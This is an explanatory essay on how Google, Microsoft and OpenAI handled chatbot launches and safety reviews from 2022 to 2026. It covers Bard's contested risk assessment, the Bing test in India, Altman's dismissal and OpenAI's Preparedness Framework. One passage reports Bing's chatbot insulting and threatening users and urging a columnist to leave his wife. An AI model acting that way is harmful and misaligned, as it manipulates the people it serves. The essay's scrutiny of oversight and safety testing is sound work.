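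ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. At a company-wide meeting in December, a Google employee asked whether keeping LaMDA back had been a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report cited by Entrepreneur. He added that Google was looking to get language models into real products. That month, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, told a conference that these technologies carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

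Dean's reason, reputational risk, differs from the Imagen paper's, which was harm to other people. The two often coincide, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice also embarrasses its maker. But reputational risk depends on what competitors do. Once the public is used to a rival's chatbot making things up, another that does so is less of a scandal, even though its bad medical advice does just as much harm to a user who follows it. The company that seems slow may then be the one whose reputation suffers.

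Pichai decided to move ahead while his executives were still talking about caution, or very soon afterwards. Google's agenda changed in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Pichai wanted a range of AI products ready immediately and relied on Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who reviewed product safety.

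An earlier New York Times article, which Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, describes the council's meeting using a recording of Jen Gennai, director of the responsible innovation group, speaking to her staff. Gennai tells them that Walker had said to the executives, "This is the company priority", followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She said some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. The recording is good evidence of what Gennai told her team, but somewhat weaker evidence of Walker's exact words.

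Google called the emergency a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Gennai told her team in December that it might have to compromise. Google scored products on several measures of readiness before launch. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", she said. Outsiders can't tell how much extra bias that would allow without knowing the scoring method. These figures are the closest thing to a numerical release threshold in this episode, and they became public only because someone told a reporter.

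In February 2023 Dean told the research division to stop sharing papers until Google had turned the work into products, according to two people who knew about the meeting. He explained that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Google's earlier policy of publishing methods but withholding models had thus held Google back more than its rivals.

### Bard opens to the public

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its own for the Bing search engine. Bard's promotional video contained a factual error. By early March the head of the project was assuring uneasy employees that Bard was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). That description set a lower standard for Bard's accuracy, since people expect a search engine to be right.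 Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and said it would soon add generative AI to search as well.

Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), reprinted in Insurance Journal, gives the fullest account of what employees thought. It draws on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third that its scuba diving tips would probably cause serious injury or death. In February someone posted in an internal group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that the chatbot got simple facts badly wrong. Workers also said that managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products.

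The most serious allegation concerns the risk assessment. Two members of Gennai's team reviewed Bard in March and concluded it was not ready. Bloomberg and The New York Times each reported what happened next, citing people familiar with the matter, and published replies from Gennai.

| Point at issue | What the sources said | What Gennai replied |
|---|---|---|
| The advice not to launch | Gennai removed it from the document | Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed |
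| The description of the risks | She played down their severity | She corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks |
| The decision | She overruled her team's evaluation | She passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch |

Gennai agrees that she changed the document. In her reply, she explains why she thought the advice did not belong there and does not deny removing it. Whether she made the risks look smaller is still in dispute, and only comparing the two versions of the document could settle it. The two newspapers may also have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent accounts would be.

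Gennai's explanation is hard to reconcile with the review outline, which has reviewers decide whether to pursue an application. The outline is undated, though, and it states that every review is different and reserves some decisions for executives. Still, her explanation means that Google could take away its reviewers' say over a launch by calling the product an experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also thought the public might forgive the faults of a product described that way.

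Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in the teams that applied the Principles. Google told the Times that it had limited the launch because of the internal debates, and Gennai said further training, guardrails and disclaimers had made the chatbot safer. Bloomberg found some employees who thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The Washington Post interviewed 11 current and former employees and learned of a list of about 20 policy priorities for Bard, which one employee called "reasonably clear and relatively robust". Others thought the scoring was largely for show and would have preferred Google to disclose its training data or let outside experts examine the model.

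### Why Google had waited

Google had to defend its earlier slowness in court that October, in the US government's antitrust case over search. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, testified that "it was not quite yet responsible" to give users the technology, because of concerns about factuality and toxicity. The Justice Department argued that Google had delayed to protect its search monopoly, and cited how quickly it launched AI products after Microsoft's move as proof (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Raghavan was under oath, but Google had an interest in his answer, since any other would have helped the government's case.

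Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who left Google in 2022 and started a rival company, agreed with the government about Google's motive. He told The Washington Post that Google wasn't cautious and that they just "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams". The speed of the launch suggests that Google's technology was already well advanced, and Raghavan testified that the company had been "gradually developing it" out of public view. This does not prove Suleyman's claim, because a company can have a product well advanced and sincerely think it unsafe.

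The years of waiting don't show why Google delayed either, because every motive favoured delay until ChatGPT came out. Releasing a chatbot could have hurt users, embarrassed Google and drawn people away from the search pages where it sold advertising. After ChatGPT, the commercial argument favoured launching, although ChatGPT's release had done nothing to make LaMDA's successor more truthful. Google then launched Bard over the objections of its own reviewers. Its ethical concerns may well have been genuine, but they did not stop the launch once Google had a strong business reason for it, which it had not had before.

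Google could have taken a reasonable defence from its own Principles. Reviewers applying them were supposed to consider whether a technology was unique or generally available. In 2020 Meena would have been new to the public. By March 2023 around 100 million people were using ChatGPT each month, so one more chatbot added less risk than the first. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2019, when it released larger versions of GPT-2 partly because others could build them. But Google's reviewers were also supposed to consider scale, and Google, with billions of users, could spread a faulty chatbot further than almost anyone. Neither Gennai nor Gabriel seems to have offered this defence to reporters, who heard mostly about experiments and guardrails.

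Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google that spring and began warning publicly about AI escaping human control. On 1 May he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google "has acted very responsibly". He was free to criticise Google by then, so his praise deserves some weight, but it was very general and did not mention Bard's risk assessment. He had also told The New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, which fits the withholding of LaMDA better than the launch of Bard.

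El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a research scientist who resigned in February, judged the company far more harshly. He accused Google of "research censorship" after its reviewers demanded substantial changes to his paper on the privacy and security risks of large models, and he called the release of such systems "premature deployment". His criticism was mostly about how Google treated its researchers and products, while Hinton spoke mostly about what AI might eventually do.

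### "Both bold and responsible"

On 10 May 2023, seven weeks after Bard opened, Manyika published Google's position in *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start*. He wrote that the company's approach to AI "must be both bold and responsible", meaning that it should get the most benefit for society while addressing the challenges, guided by the Principles. He admitted a "natural tension between the two" and said Google should embrace it productively. He argued that a company can be truly bold in the long term only if it is responsible from the start.

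Manyika deserves credit for mentioning the tension, but his sentence rules out little beyond never releasing anything and releasing something with no safeguards, and no large company was proposing either. Google could have delayed Bard for another year to improve its accuracy and called that responsible from the start and bold in the long term. It could say the same of launching in March with a disclaimer, and in effect it did. Because the principle fits both choices, it is no use in deciding between them.

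The claim about the long term could be false. Manyika seems to have meant that careless launches make people trust a company less, so caution helps the company in the end. Pichai had made a similar point to employees in February, writing that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time. That is surely true sometimes. But companies have to decide whether to release a product this month or next, when the tension between boldness and responsibility is worst. If a rival can take a company's users in the short term, the promise that the two will eventually stop conflicting is little help to a reviewer who thinks the product isn't ready.

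"From the start" could be read more strictly, to mean that safeguards must be in place before launch. The two reviewers' assessment would then have been a serious obstacle for Bard. Google could still answer that it had added guardrails before 21 March, and Manyika's text contains no standard for judging whether they were good enough.

Manyika did give one example of a real restriction, Google's Universal Translator, an experimental service that dubs a video into another language and matches the speaker's lips to the new words. Because the same tool could produce convincing fakes, Google gave it only to authorised partners. The company accepted a smaller audience to reduce the risk, and an outsider could notice if it broke the rule. Within a couple of months, Google had dropped even the admission of tension, writing in *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI* that being bold and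 being responsible "are not at odds with each other".

*Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google* (Doshi, 2023), addressed to the US Senate on 1 November 2023, describes more concretely what Google did before it released Bard. Hundreds of employees from varied backgrounds volunteered to try to make the chatbot break Google's policies. Testers also looked for answers that made Bard seem like a person, and Google then restricted Bard's use of "I" statements so that users would be less likely to mistake it for one. Google limited the number of interactions, and gave users a button for checking answers in Search and links for reporting problems. Doshi also listed general practices for generative AI, such as filtering outputs and releasing first to trusted testers.

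These steps are far more useful than Manyika's sentence because an investigator could ask how many volunteers took part and what they found, and anyone could open Bard and see whether it talked about itself. In the work on "I" statements, Google found a fault through testing and changed the product before release. Employees who tested Bard also reported dangerous advice about planes and diving, but neither Doshi nor anyone else at Google had said publicly how bad a fault would have to be to stop a launch.

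Google extended its reviews in 2023. In April, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, apart from those by Google Cloud and in certain sensitive areas. By the end of the year, the company was reviewing all generative AI projects and had more than doubled its reviews, to over 500, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Both accounts may be accurate, since they describe different points in the year.

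In one of those reviews, Google reconsidered realistic pictures of people, the problem that had troubled Imagen's developers. It weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators, and this time decided to make the technology available, with strict testing, filters and other guardrails. It was already offering Imagen to Cloud customers. Better filters may have justified the change, but Google published no measurements to compare with those from 2022. Google did not revise the Principles until February 2025, so the objectives and the four prohibited uses were the same for both decisions.

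## ChatGPT, Bing and the boards meant to review them

Google's reviewers lost their say over Bard partly because, by Gennai's account, an experiment did not need their approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up checks that looked stronger before the race began. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, and a joint committee of the two companies, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models before release. But in 2022, according to the nonprofit board's own directors, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the board in advance. That same year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without the joint committee's approval.

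### What each board could do

OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, but left it under the control of the original nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors had to put OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit humanity, ahead of investors' returns. By November 2023 there were six directors. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three came from outside it. They were Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

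Altman cited the board's power over him to reassure the public. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he told a conference in June 2023, as Bajekal and Perrigo later quoted in a TIME profile. But firing the chief executive is a crude way to govern releases, and the directors could use their milder powers only on matters they knew about. McCauley later testified that the structure relied on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

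Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, according to a paper Microsoft prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then ran a second safety review of its own on the finished product.

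Microsoft did not give the thresholds in that paper or explain what would happen if one company went ahead without the other's agreement. Toner's account in court in 2026 was less flattering. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, she compared building AI models to alchemy because nobody had a clear-cut way to test them for safety, and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

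### ChatGPT and the directors

"We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But Toner, who had no such tie to Musk, had made the same complaint before the trial.

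Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the 2023 crisis, replied to Toner in The Economist. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair defence against the charge that OpenAI rushed out a dangerous model, and it makes it more plausible that executives thought the launch too minor to mention. But it doesn't explain why the directors learned from social media about what was, in hindsight, the most important decision OpenAI had made.

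The Deployment Safety Board might not have caught the problem either. Its thresholds were based on what a model could do, and ChatGPT's abilities were only modestly new. The main change was a free chat window that anyone could use, which drew tens of millions of people within weeks and led Google to declare its code red. A review of dangerous abilities would have had no particular reason to consider how a launch would affect the industry's pace, although the Charter had raised that concern in 2018. The nonprofit board was the natural place to discuss that concern.

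### The Bing test in India

Microsoft was meanwhile testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told The New York Times that June, in a story that NZ Herald republished, that he had heard Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before the test. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling out the new Bing more widely.

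Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. His mention of a predecessor is odd because Microsoft's paper had dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the joint board reviewed it.

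The false denial did some damage while it stood. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the India story Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint", noted that Microsoft denied it, and predicted that readers looking for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo was right on the central facts, although his knowledge was second-hand and he had obvious strong views about his former employer. A company spokesman speaking on the record would normally look like a safer source than he did.

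Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation, which reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. The breach was therefore mainly Microsoft's, but Altman did not mention it during the many hours he spent briefing the board. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage from the investigation in which an employee asked McCauley, as she was leaving a board meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored".

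Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the same test in May 2026. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she worried about precedent. As *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) paraphrases her testimony, the company needed processes that it knew people were "following reliably" as the technology grew more powerful. This is the rehearsal argument that OpenAI had made for GPT-2, and the India test failed by that standard.

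### Which features had the safety board approved?

The directors had a related dispute with Altman in the winter of 2022. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes it in *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman. The directors were discussing three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved all three. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

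Altman's inaccurate summary could have been an honest mistake, since a chief executive may not follow every item through a committee. But the directors could not see the safety board's work unless somebody gave them its records. If Toner had accepted Altman's summary, she would have thought two features had passed a review when they had not.

Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman.

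Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's statement supports a narrower claim about what Altman told her, and does not by itself establish that the model skipped the review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, said that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed that Molo's version of the facts was true, so his opinion is not additional evidence for it.

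### Bing meets the public

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users. Several teams had already tried to make it misbehave, some acting as attackers and some as ordinary users. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly because of the risk of inaccurate and unpredictable answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*.

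Users soon found that in long conversations Bing's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted people, threatened a few of them and insisted that the year was still 2022. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published a two-hour exchange in which it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day. Four days later, after complaints from people who had enjoyed the longer chats, it raised the limits to six and 60.

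Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended this approach that month. "You have to get it out and test it with people," he told Axios, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The Bing launch partly supports his view. Microsoft hosted the model, released it gradually and had a workable fix within ten days, and nobody seems to have suffered serious harm.

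But Microsoft had already tested Bing in India, where users had reported strange behaviour months before. Releasing a product in stages is useful only if someone studies the results of one stage before starting the next, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the safety board had the reports from India and let the wider launch go ahead, so Microsoft twice suffered the drawbacks of testing on the public, including embarrassment.

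In March 2023, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later, The New York Times reported the following month. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term simply because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

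The email is one executive's view and does not prove that anyone skipped a test because of it. Schillace's advice assumes that a company can tell in advance which faults it will be able to fix later, but safety reviews exist in large part to find that out. His prediction about being first also held up poorly for Bing, which reached users six weeks before Bard and still has only a small share of the search market.

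### Delay as a costly signal

A company's declaration of its commitment to safety gives the public little information, since a careless company can make the same one. Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels addressed this problem in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They used an idea from the study of international relations, the costly signal, which is a statement or action that will harm the sender's political position, reputation or finances if they fail to follow through.

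The paper distinguishes four ways of making a signal costly:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can win some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

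Holding back a finished product can work the same way. Suppose a lab would earn $100 million by launching three months early. A lab that cared only about money would wait only if looking careful were worth more than that. Outsiders who think that unlikely can reasonably take the delay as a sign that the lab cares about something else.

Toner and her co-authors applied this to the AI companies. They thought OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was a real signal of concern for safety, but that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. By contrast, they wrote, Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot in 2022 showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

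The argument works only when outsiders know that the product was ready and that waiting was expensive. Google's years of withholding LaMDA are a poor signal because releasing it could have hurt Google's search business. A company may also delay because its product is bad or it lacks computing power, and then describe the wait as restraint. The paper acknowledges some of this, warning that signals can be noisy and that companies may count costs differently from governments.

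According to The New York Times, Altman complained to Toner that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. At an ordinary company Altman would have had a strong case, since directors don't usually praise a competitor in print. But OpenAI's directors owed their loyalty to its mission, and a director who thought ChatGPT had worsened a race had some reason to write about it.

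Altman then tried to get Toner off the board. McCauley testified that he went on to tell another director that McCauley wanted Toner to go, which was untrue. Whether or not he was lying, this did more to turn the directors against him than the quarrel over the paper. Toner has said that the directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal by then, and Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

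### Five days in November

That autumn Sutskever sent fellow directors about seventy pages of internal messages and other documents about Altman and Brockman. On 17 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Their public statement said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman but little other leverage. They had not warned Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, and they gave employees no examples of the conduct behind their decision. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the investor leading it made clear that it would probably go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 employees threatened to leave. Even Murati,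 who had supplied Sutskever with material, pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She wanted Altman to stay because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times reports. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

### How far the dismissal was about safety

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the previous directors' decision to remove Altman. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary of the findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors removed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development, although many people had assumed that the directors had seen something frightening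 in OpenAI's laboratory or had wanted to slow the company down. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The same summary helps the old board on one point. WilmerHale concluded that the November statement about candour had accurately given the directors' reasons, but it did not say in the summary whether Altman had misled them. OpenAI never released a full report, so outsiders cannot check how the investigators dealt with India or the GPT-4 features.

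Toner and McCauley replied in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). In her podcast interview that May, Toner accused Altman of years of withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying outright. Her account and WilmerHale's finding can both be true, because she was not claiming that a particular product had been dangerous.

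Safety did contribute to Altman's dismissal, but only indirectly. The directors thought they could not do their job, which included overseeing safety, with a chief executive they did not believe. They distrusted him partly because of what he had told them, or failed to tell them, about safety reviews. Their other complaints, about his financial interests and his treatment of executives, would have troubled the board of any company.

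Sworn evidence in Musk's lawsuit mostly supports this reading. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, argued that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. McCauley testified that the board had no "high degree of confidence at all" in the information it received. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, said on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the case against Altman had no "bright line smoking gun". He said people alleged a long series of smaller deceptions, including some about safety testing.

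The testimony also weakened the old board's case in places. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in his memo about Altman had come from Murati, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. So the directors had relied heavily on one executive, who then wanted Altman back. Field (2026) judged in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's own documents mostly confused her story. According to California Insider, Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

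In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so it does not settle whether Altman misled his directors about ChatGPT, India or GPT-4.

After the crisis, in March 2024, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Two months later it set up the board's Safety and Security Committee. None of the March changes required executives to tell the board before a launch. Campbell testified that the new directors worried her because they did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors they replaced.

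## Time for safety testing at OpenAI, from GPT-4o to o3

On 18 December 2023, less than a month after Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It explained how the company would test models for catastrophic risks and which results would stop a release. It also promised that the board would receive the documents it needed "without needing to proactively ask", which addressed one of the former directors' complaints.

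The framework set no minimum time for the tests. Over the next sixteen months, OpenAI staff and outside testers told two newspapers that they were not getting enough time.

### The first version of the framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. In each area, OpenAI would rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the ratings with safeguards were medium or below, and could keep developing it only if they were high or below.

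A model would rate high on weapons, for instance, if it could help someone who had taken one introductory biology course make a known biological threat. OpenAI would then have to lower the rating before release, perhaps by limiting the model to trusted users.

A dedicated Preparedness team would run the tests before, during and after training. It would use versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. The team would report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board. The company also promised safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how its procedures held up under "the pressures of our business or our culture".

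The advisory group could not block or "filibuster" a launch. OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members, made the final decision and could act without the group. Only the board could overrule the leadership.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025. These were the main differences:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
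| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | The model rates medium or below with its safeguards | For a High model, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Version tested | Fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse | One that almost never refuses, with fine-tuning where users could do the same |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the results | Outsiders test some models, if OpenAI thinks it necessary and they are available |
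| Safety drills | At least yearly | Lower priority than continuous red-teaming |
| What the board gets | Monthly reports and documents, without asking | Its committee sees the process and can demand reports |
| Rivals' releases | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards |

OpenAI had a good technical reason for dropping the ratings of models with safeguards in place, since a low score means little if attackers can get past the model's refusals. Under Version 2, staff therefore measure the model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards separately. However, people could look up whether a rating was medium, while the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and OpenAI's leadership can "approve or reject" the group's recommendation.

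Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the change in the version tested. According to the newsletter Obsolete, he was happy overall to see an update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped its promise to test models fine-tuned for risky fields such as bioengineering. OpenAI could answer that customers who cannot fine-tune a hosted model will never use the fine-tuned version. But the old test also gave early warning of what a model might do with a little more training, and anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune them.

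Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, focused on the removal of persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that usage rules and investigations of misuse were better ways to handle it. OpenAI's separate document for Californian and European law does include harmful manipulation. In it, the company describes its approach to that risk as "exploratory" and favors monitoring after launch over testing beforehand.

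The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership. Altman was one of its first members, so he helped oversee decisions he was responsible for. By September 2024 he had left it, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, became chair. Under version 2, the committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course where necessary. These are strong formal powers, but version 2 no longer promises that documents will be sent without a request, and the directors who learned of ChatGPT from Twitter had not known to ask about it.

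Version 2 may soon be replaced. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was preparing another version, then first rated a model Critical a few weeks later, in September 2026.

### The competitor clause

The clause on rivals applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

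- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release can raise the risk for everyone and make OpenAI's own safeguards less useful. Suppose that 100 people want a model's help with an attack and that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them. If an equally capable model without safeguards is easily available, most of the 95 will use it instead. OpenAI's strictness then mainly inconveniences biologists and security researchers doing legitimate work.

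That argument works only if attackers do switch. Some won't, because the other model is harder to run, costs more or isn't available where they live, and for them OpenAI's safeguards still matter. The condition about overall risk is supposed to cover such cases, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself and has a commercial interest in the answer. The promise to stay more protective than the rival offers little help when the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the conditions together with the permission. The requirement to announce a change is probably the most useful condition, because a company that has to admit publicly that it is weakening its safeguards will at least think about how that looks.

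Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group should also consider the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival's model could therefore lead the group to judge OpenAI's safeguards sufficient without anybody invoking the clause, and the duty to announce a change would then not apply.

### Six months, one week, a few days

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles text, images and sound. It was the company's first big chance to use the new framework. In a July story republished by the Sun Journal, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the catastrophic-risk evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources.

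In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on accounts from eight people, that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. According to TechBriefly's summary of the article, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, but some testers had less than a week for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

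| Model | Time | What the time covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released March 2023 | About six months | Review of the model before release |
| GPT-4o, released May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's own tests under the new framework |
| o3, released April 2025 | Days, for some testers | Safety evaluations by staff and outsiders |

These figures are not fully comparable. GPT-4o's outside red-teamers worked for months on earlier snapshots of the model, so the week covers only part of its testing. The six months for GPT-4 are also less impressive than they look, because Microsoft had put the model into Bing five weeks before OpenAI released it and had tried an early version in India before that. Still, testing time has clearly become shorter. Eight sources is a good number for a story of this kind, and OpenAI confirmed the week for GPT-4o.

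A member of the Preparedness team confirmed this to the Post, speaking anonymously but on the company's behalf. He said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that afterwards the team had said, "Let's not do it again." The team had done dry runs for weeks so it could start as soon as the model arrived, and had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

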